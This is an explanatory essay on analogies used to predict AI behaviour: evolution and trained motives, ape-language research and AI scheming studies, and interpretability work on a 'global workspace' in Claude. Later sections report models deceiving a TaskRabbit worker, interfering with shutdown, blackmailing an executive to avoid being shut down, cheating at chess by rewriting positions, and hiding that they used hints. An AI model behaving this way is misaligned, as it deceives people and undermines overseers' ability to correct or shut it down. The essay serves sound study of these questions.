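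| Radiation inside should be closely matched to radiation outside | In simple models, the sound inside does not have a thermal spectrum |
| Entropy (a measure of disorder) is proportional to the horizon's area | It is not |

Curiel wants physicists to check each of these differences, though he does not think any of them must ruin the analogy. The change of scale is harmless here because it leaves the predicted temperature the same. The difference in entropy would be critical to someone using a fluid to work out a black hole's entropy, but it matters less to whether black holes radiate at all. The sound that leaks back is more worrying because it involves short wavelengths, the ones in doubt.

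Curiel considers the first difference the most serious. Hawking's calculation ignores any effect of the radiation on the space around it. In a dumb hole, the sound is a disturbance of the same fluid whose flow creates the horizon, so an experiment on a dumb hole may not show what happens when the radiation is separate from what creates the horizon.

### What people would need to know about black holes

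For the inference from fluids to be a strong one, physicists would need independent evidence of at least three things:

- At ordinary wavelengths, quantum fields near a black hole behave as they do in Hawking's model.
- Whatever happens at the shortest wavelengths, the waves emerge in their lowest-energy state, as judged by someone falling freely.
- Nothing that the model leaves out, such as the effect of the radiation on the hole, prevents the radiation.

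Someone who knew all three would have little need for the fluid experiments, because she could rely on Hawking's calculation. The experiments are more useful to people who have some evidence for the first and are unsure about the second. The experiments can show that a failure of the usual equations at short wavelengths need not stop the radiation, but they cannot show that the second is true of black holes.

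Evidence for the first may come from the early universe, where the same combination of quantum fields and curved space predicts how matter began to clump together. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) cites many observations that support the theory there, and treats this as a key difference from the case of Hawking radiation. A laboratory model of the early universe therefore has a target whose equations people have at least partly tested. Crowther and colleagues are less convinced, because the observations support the theory only in combination with a disputed account of how the universe expanded, and a rival account predicts the same pattern without the theory.

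## What does human evolution show about how trained AI systems will behave?

Nobody has even a partly tested equation for how the motives of an AI system depend on its training. People who worry about systems more capable than today's have therefore often argued from the one process that we know has produced minds like ours, natural selection. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes.
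2. It produced humans, who mostly want other things, such as good food and company, and who often use contraception.
3. Training also shapes an AI system by selecting for results.
4. Therefore an AI system may come to want something other than what its developers trained it for.

Inclusive genetic fitness is an animal's success at passing copies of its genes to later generations, both through its own offspring and through relatives it has helped. Saying that an AI system "wants" something need only mean that the system steers towards it, whether or not the system feels anything.

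| Human evolution (source) | AI training (target) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps what works, whatever the reason it works | Keeps what works, whatever the reason it works | Positive analogy |
| Changes genomes, which then build brains | Changes the network itself | Negative analogy |
| Nobody supervises | Developers can inspect and correct | Negative analogy |
| Living conditions later changed a great deal | Unknown for future systems | Neutral analogy |
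| Humans want things other than genetic fitness | Systems may want things other than their training target | Projected feature |

### How good results can leave motives open

Some of our ancestors liked sweet food more than others did, partly because of their genes. Ripe fruit is sweet and nourishing, so those who liked it ate better and had more children, who inherited the preference. This could happen without anyone caring about nourishment or genes.

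A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Developers choose a loss function, which gives worse answers a higher number. In gradient descent, a computer works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Suppose a tiny network is trained to score foods by their energy, and the correct score is 3 × calories. Its output is a × sweetness + b × calories, where a and b are its weights. All the training examples are fruits with 2 units of sweetness and 2 of calories, so the correct score is always 6. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, the network outputs 2, and the loss (the square of the error) is 16. With a step size of 0.05, the first step raises both weights by 0.8, which brings the output to 5.2 and the loss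 to 0.64. After a few more steps, a is very close to 2, b is very close to 1, and the loss is almost zero.

Given a diet drink with 2 units of sweetness and no calories, this network outputs 4, though the correct score is 0. If a had started at 0 and b at 1, training would have ended with the two weights swapped, and the network would have output 2. Both networks score fruit perfectly, and training could not separate sweetness from calories because the two always went together in fruit.

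A network this small has no goals, but it illustrates the premise that the evolution argument relies on, which is that selecting for results does not determine what mechanism produces them. That premise can be stated without mentioning evolution. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a blog post from January 2026, does so and treats evolution as one piece of evidence for the premise rather than as an argument in its own right.

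### From a possibility to a prediction

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses evolution to illustrate how one search can create another. Natural selection searched among bodies and brains and produced humans, who search for ways to get what they want. Training might likewise produce a system that pursues an objective of its own. The paper in effect calls this possibility plausible, and asks when it would happen and what the objective would be.

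Soares (2022) went much further in *A central AI alignment problem*. He argues that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not start eating in order to increase it, and they invented condoms. Soares expects that, similarly, once AI systems can master fields far beyond their training, the good behaviour that developers trained into them will "predictably fail to generalize" to those fields, unless somebody first solves this problem, which he thinks almost nobody is working on.

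He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on evolution. Almost every kind of training rewards accurate beliefs, so very different systems should converge on good ways of thinking. He argues that nothing comparable pulls them towards the goals their developers prefer.

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". They think it will be as hard to predict what a powerful AI will do as it would have been to predict that natural selection would lead to people who enjoy ice cream or peacocks with enormous tails. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by critics of the book, quotes their statement that there will not be "a simple, predictable relationship" between what developers have in mind and what they get. Soares explained the book's title on the podcast Clearer Thinking by saying that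 if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Whether that happens also depends on how powerful the AIs are, which is a separate question from what they want.

### What the argument needs from evolution

In Bartha's terms, the link has four critical features:

- A process keeps whatever gives good results, without checking why it does.
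- Several different motives would give those results in the conditions where the process operates.
- Later conditions separate the motives.
- Nobody corrects the motives in time.

Sex, DNA and millions of years are not on the list, so pointing out that computers lack them does not by itself weaken the argument. The final item matters only if the claim is that wrong motives will last, not just that they can arise.

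### Evolution has no goal

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* includes the objection that evolution is not a person, so it had no goal for humans to depart from. The paper also shows how to repair the argument by comparing genetic fitness with a loss function. Neither evolution nor gradient descent has a goal, but the argument only requires a standard that determines which changes last, and both processes have one.

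An AI system could go wrong because its developers chose a loss function that doesn't capture what they want, or because the system's motives don't match the loss function. Human evolution can illustrate only the second problem, because evolution had no developer who wanted a particular result.

The same post raises a better objection about what evolution selected for. Biologists use "gene" both for a stretch of DNA and for the unit of heredity that passes a trait to offspring. Selection favours the spread of traits. If it favoured the number of DNA molecules, our cells ought to be full of spare copies, which take few resources to make, and they aren't. A couple who hope for grandchildren who take after them want something fairly close to genetic fitness, even if they have never heard of DNA. Plenty of people want no children, so there is still a gap between what people want and genetic fitness,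 but it is smaller than the remark "people don't care about their genes" suggests.

### Evolution shapes genomes, not finished brains

The next difference weakens the analogy more. Selection changed genomes, which build brains that then learn for decades, whereas gradient descent directly changes the network's own weights. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, notes that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the neocortex alone has over 100 trillion connections. Almost everything an adult knows must therefore come from learning. To make people pursue genetic fitness, the genome would have had to lead everyone, however they were raised, to form an abstract idea that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published only in 1964.

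Hubinger and colleagues had already mentioned this difference in 2019. Early humans could not have worked out from what they saw and heard that DNA existed, so they would have needed an inborn model of it.

The failure of early humans to pursue genetic fitness is almost no evidence that it is hard to give a learner a chosen goal even when the learner understands that goal. Early humans didn't understand genetic fitness, so we would expect them not to have pursued it whether the claim is true or false, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1.

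AI systems that learn from human writing are in a different position from evolving humans. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that these systems have to grasp ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early. He accepts that a system could understand honesty without being motivated by it, but he thinks early understanding makes it more likely that such ideas will shape its motives.

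Soares can reply that many people now understand genetic fitness, and hardly any of them have adopted it as a goal. This is evidence that a learner who already has motives won't drop them on discovering what selected them. It would apply to an AI system that acquired its motives before learning what its developers wanted, but the human case is a poor guide to a system that learned what they wanted first.

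Adjusting a network's weights directly does not rule out wrong motives, though. In the fruit example, gradient descent did this and the network received the calories as an input, but it still came to rely partly on sweetness.

### New people in new circumstances

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the argument misdescribes humans as a system trained in one setting and then used in another. Nobody alive today grew up among the hunter-gatherers of 100,000 years ago. Each person starts learning afresh, and someone who loves ice cream does so partly because her brain rewarded her for eating it. On Pope's view, ancestral and modern humans are two sets of learners who grew up in different environments and learned different things, so the differences between them are no evidence of how one trained system will behave when its circumstances change.

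Pope is right about individuals, but the inborn rewards that guide a child's learning, including the pleasure of sweetness, come largely from a genome that has changed little. Selection shaped those rewards before ice cream existed, and they now teach people to overeat. The closest parallel in AI would be developers who perfect a reward on one set of tasks and then use it to train a new system on different tasks. That is a real danger, but it differs from the one Soares warned about, in which a system changes its behaviour after its training appears to have succeeded.

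His warning gets some support from people who first encountered an invention as adults. American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it. Pope could answer that adults never stop learning, so the women's training had not ended. Neither the human species nor a human adult is quite like the many AI systems whose weights stay fixed while people use them.

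### Developers can check and correct

Our ancestors had no ice cream, so selection could not act against a craving for it. Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that developers are better placed because they can penalise behaviour they don't want. For example, if the tiny network is trained on the diet drink as well as the fruit, the only weights that give zero loss are 0 for sweetness and 3 for calories, which is the correct rule.

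*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing AI training to a process that has a supervisor. Dog breeders decide which animals mate, and they can select for a gentle temperament as well as for speed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that careful breeding for friendliness would plausibly keep working until the creatures being bred far exceeded current human abilities.

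Defenders of the evolution argument reply that developers can correct only what they notice. Adding a diet drink to the training helps only if somebody has thought of diet drinks. Soares imagines a team that uses games and simulations to teach a system to let people remove it from a game and to answer moral questions correctly. The team decides the problem was easy. Then the system gains abilities that none of the tests covered and starts to resist being shut down.

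Whether this difference is critical depends on which tests developers run, how closely they supervise a system in use, and whether they act on bad results, none of which we can learn from human evolution.

### Have humans failed at all?

Critics also dispute the premise that humans have turned away from genetic fitness. The human population has grown from a few million before farming to more than 8 billion. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, summarises essays by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace that make this case. Most people are still motivated to have children, humans have not gone extinct, and their descendants may one day colonise the universe. On the other side, Byrnes remarks that people who explicitly wanted to maximise their fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Most countries also now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman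 needed to keep a population steady.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because people with weaker urges spent time on other things and built an industrial civilisation. A commenter objected that nobody could measure this, whereas anyone can count babies, and the number is far better than chance but far below the maximum. The author agreed that the suggestion was the most speculative argument in the post.

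Whether humans serve genetic fitness well enough to count as a success depends on what people would accept from an AI system. A system that served its developers about as well would do much of what they wanted, but would neglect the task whenever a competing goal was stronger. This would be a nuisance if the system sorted photographs, but could kill people if it ran a power grid.

### A designer called Ev

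Byrnes shares many of these doubts about evolution as a source, although he is worried about AI. In 2021 he argued that the comparison combines three assumptions: that an automated search finds the AI, as evolution found the human brain; that the search, not a human engineer, does most of the design; and that the AI can then think without further help from the search. He expected developers to build systems that fit at most two of these assumptions. They would write the learning algorithm themselves, so their code would correspond to the genome, and training would correspond to a person's lifetime of learning.

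In 2025 Byrnes offered a replacement, a story that keeps human history but adds a designer. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them drives such as hunger, pain and a liking for novelty, tests them in Africa and then leaves them alone. When she comes back in 2025, they are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Byrnes says she would be surprised, and that developers who choose an AI's drives may be surprised too. He doesn't insist that she would be disappointed, since people can give a fictional character any goal they like.

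The story avoids several of the objections. Ev has intentions, she designs rewards instead of finished brains, and she knows that every human will learn from scratch. But the story also depends on humans' continued invention, which gave them options that did not exist when Ev tested them and so led them to surprise her. An AI system that answers questions under close supervision does not keep inventing things, and Byrnes accepts that supervision "really changes the mental image". The evidence in the story is what people have done since the Stone Age, so it supports a conclusion about AI systems that are free to learn and invent for a long time, but offers little support for conclusions about others.

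### Learning within a lifetime

If training corresponds to a lifetime of learning, how a person learns may be better evidence about AI than how the human species evolved. Experience changes the connections in a brain much as training changes the weights in a network. Pope thinks human learning is much more informative about AI than evolution is, though he calls that a very low bar. In 2022 he gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking about AI values, and evolution about 4%. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

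What people come to want is usually connected in an understandable way to what they have found rewarding. In Pope's example, someone who grew up showing affection to dogs would probably not rid the world of them if she gained enormous power. Still, people don't simply want reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. So this analogy also predicts a gap between what training rewards and what the system wants, but a smaller and less mysterious one.

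| Source | What changes | Prediction about an AI system's motives |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Genomes, with no supervisor | They may have little to do with the training target |
| Selective breeding | Genomes, with a supervisor | They will be close to what the breeder selects for, up to some level of ability |
| Learning in a lifetime | Connections in a brain | They will be related to what brought reward, but not identical |

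The human species evolved only once. Billions of people have grown up, but they are not independent cases, because they all inherited much the same inborn rewards, including pleasure in company. A snake with human intelligence, raised in a human family, would hear the same bedtime stories as the children, but without their inborn rewards it might come to care about very different things. To predict that an AI will turn out as kind as a well-raised child, developers would need to know which rewards make children kind and whether their system has anything equivalent.

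In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that the word "learning" has misled people. A network has separate phases for training and use, and it trains on several orders of magnitude more text than any person reads. The amount of text has no obvious bearing on whether rewards determine motives, but the separate phases may matter. Someone who discovers that a habit hurts their friends can start to change it that day, but a network with fixed weights can't make such a change until its developers train it again.

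### The jump from apes to humans

Soares also uses human evolution to predict that the abilities of AI systems will at some point increase very sharply. Animals' abilities improved slowly for hundreds of millions of years. Then humans built machines that let them fly much faster and higher, and carry much more, than any other animal. He calls the corresponding event in AI a "sharp left turn".

This conclusion depends on what caused the human jump and whether the same cause is present in AI development, not on whether humans care about genetic fitness.

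Pope thinks culture caused the leap in human progress. Most animals pass on only their genes, and what they have learned is lost when they die, but humans began to pass on some of their knowledge too. He supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as selection does. Brains had been learning at this rate for a long time, so progress sped up sharply as soon as people began to pass on some of the results.

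AI developers can't make a similar gain by recovering wasted learning, because they already train their systems on human knowledge. They start each large system from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that recovering the earlier work would add little. If every system used four times as much as the one before, all the earlier systems together would have used only a third as much as the newest (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on).

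Pope concludes that people should not cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. He imagines a firm whose cars sometimes exploded because it had fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers could learn nothing from this except not to use landmines. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, answered that this standard would rule out almost every argument from a reference class. Pope's rule seems right for the landmines, where everyone knows why the cars exploded, but it is much less convincing when people still disagree about the cause.

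They do disagree about what caused the human jump. Kulveit (2023) replied in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that Pope's account of evolutionary history is misleading. Young songbirds learn songs from older birds, and chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching one another, so some animals had culture without making a similar jump. Something else must have let human knowledge keep building up.

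Byrnes thinks passing on ideas is only part of the explanation. People also judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. In January 2025 he thought the AI systems of the time did this only to a small degree. He expected a later advance to supply the rest, more probably over a couple of years than in a single training run. Christiano instead thinks selection began to favour intelligence strongly only late in our history, and that ability then grew steadily. Developers have been selecting AI systems for usefulness all along, so if he is right, there is less reason to expect a jump in their abilities.

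Commenters under Pope's post have more recently asked whether newer training methods have brought AI closer to evolution after all. Developers now train systems to reason at length before they answer. This reasoning might correspond to what an animal learns in its lifetime, with training as the slower process of selection. One reply is that developers can train a system on the content of its reasoning as well as on the result, whereas evolution could not write an animal's experiences into its genes. The system also keeps what it already knew, whereas a baby does not inherit what its parents learned.

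Pope thinks AI could still advance very quickly if AI systems speed up AI research or gather their own data. But people would need to study AI research to judge how likely that is, and the history of apes would be of little help.

The predictions about motives and ability can therefore fail independently. An early grasp of human ideas is relevant mainly to what an AI system will want, while the passing on of knowledge is relevant mainly to whether its abilities will jump. Soares's full prediction, that abilities will leap ahead and good behaviour will fail to keep up, requires both predictions to hold. *The Selfish Machine* concerns a different conclusion drawn from evolution, that AIs might share the selfishness and hunger for power of evolved creatures. That would require AI systems to have gone through something like the ruthless competition that produced those traits in animals.

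### Possible, likely or the default

One case is enough to show that something can happen, so human evolution is good evidence that AI systems could acquire goals their developers did not intend. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this, and some defenders of the analogy claim no more. They use evolution to notice ways training might go wrong, and look elsewhere for evidence that it will.

Anyone who argues from evolution that unintended goals are likely has to estimate how similar evolution is to AI training. In the formula from the gardener's tomatoes, P = r·a + (1 − r)·b, r is now the probability that whatever separated human motives from genetic fitness also operates in AI training. Selection had to work through genomes, towards a goal that no early human could understand, so r should be fairly low, say 0.2. If the same thing does operate, unintended goals are almost certain, so a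 is 0.95. If it doesn't, their probability is b. A critic who thinks training otherwise works well might set b at 0.1, which gives P = 0.27. A defender who expects trouble for other reasons might set b at 0.8, which gives P = 0.83.

These two people agree completely about evolution but disagree about b. They would do better to discuss Soares's other argument, that training pulls every system towards accurate beliefs but pulls none towards the goals its developers prefer.

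Unintended goals could be the default, meaning what happens if nobody takes steps to prevent it, and still be unlikely if developers know what to do and do it. Milk goes sour by default, for example, but most of the milk that people drink is fresh because they refrigerate it. Human evolution is weak evidence even about the default, since it is a single case with a very unusual target. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a bolder conclusion, that systems built with anything like current methods will end up with the wrong goals despite their developers' efforts. Nobody made any such effort during human evolution, so it cannot show whether developers' efforts would fail.

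## What do human and animal minds show about how AI systems will behave?

Human minds evolved only once, but psychologists can study them and the minds of other animals at any time. Many forecasts about AI therefore start from how people, apes or dogs behave. These comparisons can rest on three kinds of similarity, and each kind needs a different argument to connect it to the conclusion.

| What the system shares with people or animals | Conclusion | Link the argument needs |
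|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour | A similar process inside it produces that behaviour | Little else is likely to produce the behaviour |
| Its internal organisation | Its parts do similar jobs | The job depends on the organisation they share |
| Its origin in human writing | It has human traits | Learning to write like people instils the trait, and later training leaves it in place |

Analogies between chatbots and people can rest on behaviour or on origin. Someone might argue that a chatbot must be afraid because it writes like a frightened person, or expect it to be vain because it learned from vain people.

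### Signs that are easy to copy

In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook injected octopuses with a little acid. Afterwards they avoided the chamber where this had happened and came to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic. Octopuses can't have learned to act this way from descriptions of pain, so their behaviour is fairly good evidence that the injection hurt.

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. It learns from a huge amount of human writing, including descriptions of pain, so it can write what a person in pain would write whether or not it feels anything. A system trained this way can pass behavioural tests designed for animals by reproducing the behaviour they measure. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch called this the gaming problem in 2023, and suggested looking for evidence in how the system computes, not only in what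 it writes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that animals in pain tend an injury 80% of the time and animals that feel nothing do so 10% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 8. Suppose a language model would complain about an insult 90% of the time if insults hurt it and 85% of the time if they didn't, because people in its training text complain about them. That ratio is about 1.06. The complaint is therefore almost no evidence that the model has feelings, and the possibility that it is imitation is no evidence that the model lacks them.

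Imitation is less of a problem for predicting what a system will do than for inferring what goes on inside it. A program that imitates a swindler well enough can take people's money, whatever its inner process. But that process matters when circumstances change. A person who says she is hungry will probably go and look for food, while a parrot that has learned the sentence may not.

A model can also easily copy human explanations. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked one of them how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Measurements inside the model indicated that it had instead combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language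 Models*, compare this with the way people invent reasons for what they do. In one experiment, people who picked one of two photographs and were then given the other without noticing often explained why they had chosen the one they were given. The likeness may be shallow, since the school method appeared many times in the model's training text and the model may simply have repeated it.

### The chimpanzees that seemed to talk

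In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised an infant chimpanzee named Washoe much like a child and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Francine Patterson reported that her gorilla, Koko, knew more than 1,000 signs. By 1978 many researchers thought people would soon be able to talk to apes.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace had the same hope for a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky. But Terrace also recorded Nim's sessions and counted his signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting Nim to make the signs they wanted. Nim's most famous "sentence" had 16 signs and was a string of requests for an orange. He may have learned only that frantic signing brought food sooner. Terrace published his results in 1979, and funding for the field collapsed.

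*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want it to have, has repeated some of the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. The ape researchers had grown fond of their animals, reported the best moments without counting the rest, and never settled what would count as language. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan on a lake, a single observation couldn't show whether she had invented a word for the swan or had named the lake and then the swan.

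Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found similar gaps in the AI experiments. In a famous story from 2023, the language model GPT-4 falsely told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it was blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. In another experiment, models gave wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects after researchers told them to. That result fits equally well with the claim that models can hide their abilities and the claim that they follow instructions.

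Several experiments told a model to finish a task at all costs and also to let itself be shut down. Some models then interfered with the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If its answers about desserts are just as inconsistent, the original result may have more to do with conflicting instructions than with a drive to survive.

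They also compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is weak evidence of how he behaves off stage. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting desire from one role. It is less reassuring about harm, because an actor's gun fires blanks, but an AI system playing a criminal can send real money if it is connected to a bank account.

They also reviewed some stronger evidence. They accept that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in a study of chess, where it tried to rewrite the positions of the pieces in 74% of games. DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8% of games. The study's definition of a hack was loose enough to include some moves that may have been poor play rather than cheating.

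### How far does the ape parallel go?

The comparison with ape research is itself an argument from analogy. Its source is the ape research of the 1970s, its target is research on scheming by AI systems, and the feature it projects is that striking reports may not survive better tests. The analogy depends on a similarity in methods. Whether they study chimpanzees or computers, researchers will get unreliable results if they prompt the behaviour they hope to see and report only the best examples.

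One objection to the analogy is that AI systems improve quickly and chimpanzees don't, which Summerfield and colleagues concede. Their criticism of the methods still holds, because better models don't make an old experiment more rigorous. The difference would be critical if they had concluded that research on AI scheming will fail as ape language research did. They call for better experiments instead, partly because they take the danger of scheming seriously. Their criticisms concern experiments available in mid-2025 and don't automatically apply to later ones.

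Another objection is that a single case is enough when people are worried about the worst that could happen. One reply is the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. She may be a cheat or may have made a mistake, and one call isn't enough to tell which. A well-documented case can show that something is possible, but estimating how often it will happen takes repeated trials.

Some researchers reply that they can see the scheming in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Summerfield and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but they point to a study in which models that had used a hint mentioned it only 20–30% of the time. They also reject the idea that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence.

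### Checks from animal psychology

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real ability. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the example of dogs that failed a test of tracking a hidden object. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. The dogs searched badly, and researchers concluded that they could not follow the hidden reward. Later work found that the container had distracted them, and they did better on other tests.

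Language models have had a similar problem with arithmetic. They read text in chunks called tokens. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, but a long number can be split into awkward pieces. Earlier models made many mistakes with large sums but did much better when researchers changed how the digits were grouped, so their poor scores were partly due to the format of the question.

| Problem | Case from animal research | Check for an AI system |
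|---|---|---|
| Unintended cues | Clever Hans, a horse whose owner unknowingly signalled the answers to sums | Remove hints about the expected answer |
| Selected examples | "Water bird" | Count every run, including dull ones |
| A simpler explanation | Nim's requests for food | Keep the conflict but use a harmless story |
| An unsuitable test | Dogs and the container | Test the same ability in several formats |

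Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to use such checks to avoid both overestimating and underestimating a system. For example, an image recogniser that relies largely on textures and patterns may seem to see as people do because it beats them at naming objects, but changes too small for a person to notice can make it fail.

Anyone who claims that a system behaves like people also needs to know how people behave. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine tests that researchers use on AI systems, covering subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test about supportive remarks, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A system with a perfect score would therefore often have answered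 differently from the people it was supposed to resemble.

### Looking for a workspace

Experiments on what happens inside a system can avoid some of the problems with imitation. People don't notice most of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts her posture and controls her breathing while she thinks about something else. She can describe and reason about a thought that comes to mind, but not about most of this other activity.

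In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately, and that a small amount of information at a time enters a workspace all of them can use. According to the theory, this is why someone who notices a red light can say so, remember it and press the brake.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, measured how a small change in each number would alter the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged the effects over 1,000 texts, and then used the model's own method of turning its final layer into words.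 Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activity at one layer, J is the average effect of that activity on the final layer, and W turns final-layer activity into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity, on average, makes the model more likely to output. The averaging matters because activity that represents France might lead the model to output "Paris" in a question about capitals, but its most consistent effect over many texts might be to make "France" more likely.

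The researchers then tested whether this activity had five features that people associate with conscious thought.

| Feature | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report it | Replace the sport it has chosen with another | In tests like this, the new word reached the top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Instructions can control it | Ask it to think of citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting | "Orange" appeared in the reading, though not in the copied text |
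| Reasoning uses it | Replace "spider" with "ant" in a question about the number of legs on an animal that spins webs | The answer changed from 8 to 6, and similar swaps worked in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Many processes can use it | Replace "France" with "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents | Swaps of this kind worked in 76 of 192 trials |
| Routine processing can do without it | Replace "Spanish" with "French" while the model reads Spanish | It named a French author when asked for one in the passage's language, but went on writing Spanish |

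The first result might seem inevitable, since the method looks for activity that affects words. The researchers therefore split the activity for each concept into the part their method picked out, which made up only 6–7% of its variation, and the rest. Swapping the small part put the new word among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

Researchers planted a concept in a model's activity and asked whether it detected an unusual thought. It named the right concept in most trials. The model could have learned from human writing how people describe a thought, but not which concept the researchers had planted, so copying alone can't explain its success. Its reports depended on something inside the model, which is evidence that it had access to that information, but such access need not involve any feeling.

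### What the workspace study leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and they don't claim that it has every feature in the theory of the human workspace. The theory describes separate specialised processors and loops that keep a thought active, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the workspace.

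Dehaene and colleagues, whose version of the theory inspired much of the work, call the finding a landmark. They think such a workspace may be a general solution for flexible thinking, but add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. In another commentary in the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some of Claude's internal information is unusually available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that it forms one unified workspace. The method selects activity with large effects on future words, so researchers should expect that activity to be widely influential even if it works through several unrelated mechanisms.

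In one experiment, researchers suppressed Claude's workspace activity. Claude still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in more mechanical language with fewer references to feeling. Suppression had the same effect when they asked it to describe a person opening a letter from someone long out of touch. The workspace therefore helps Claude write about experience in general, so the change in its descriptions of itself is little evidence that it had been reporting a feeling of its own.

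The same tool is more useful for finding out why a model behaves well. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When researchers removed the model's internal activity connected with words such as "fake" and "fictional", it wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%. A firm conscience may therefore not fully explain its earlier restraint.

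It still declined in the other 167, often because it judged blackmail wrong. So its original restraint had more than one source, and suspecting a test would give no protection in a situation it believed was real. The 7% figure is rough because all the runs came from six versions of the same scenario.

### Where human psychology predicted well and badly

The study also tested more specific predictions from human psychology. When a sight or sound is barely strong enough to notice, people tend either to notice it or to miss it, with little in between. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude an artificial blend of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, Claude's activity followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it settled close to one country or the other. They found this across 16 pairs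 of countries and 40 sentences, using a measurement that did not rely on their word-finding method.

| Prediction from people | Result in Claude | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous input tips towards one reading | Activity settled on one country | Yes |
| Trying to ignore something brings it to mind | The concept appeared more often than with no instruction | Yes, but the cause is unclear |
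| Only three or four items fit in mind at once | About six unrelated words from a list were present, but nearly all of 80 related ones | Only in part |
| Exam questions need deliberate thought | Multiple-choice scores barely changed when researchers suppressed the workspace | No |

Telling Claude to ignore a concept resembles a well-known experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. But mentioning a concept to Claude sometimes had almost as much effect as telling it to concentrate on it. Claude may therefore have been reacting to the word, without anything like a person's struggle to suppress a thought.

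Claude was probably representing the category "animals" rather than remembering 80 related words separately. After reading a few animal names, it had activity for nearly all the animals on the list, including ones it had not reached yet. With unrelated words, only one or two were present in any single layer, which is below the human figure.

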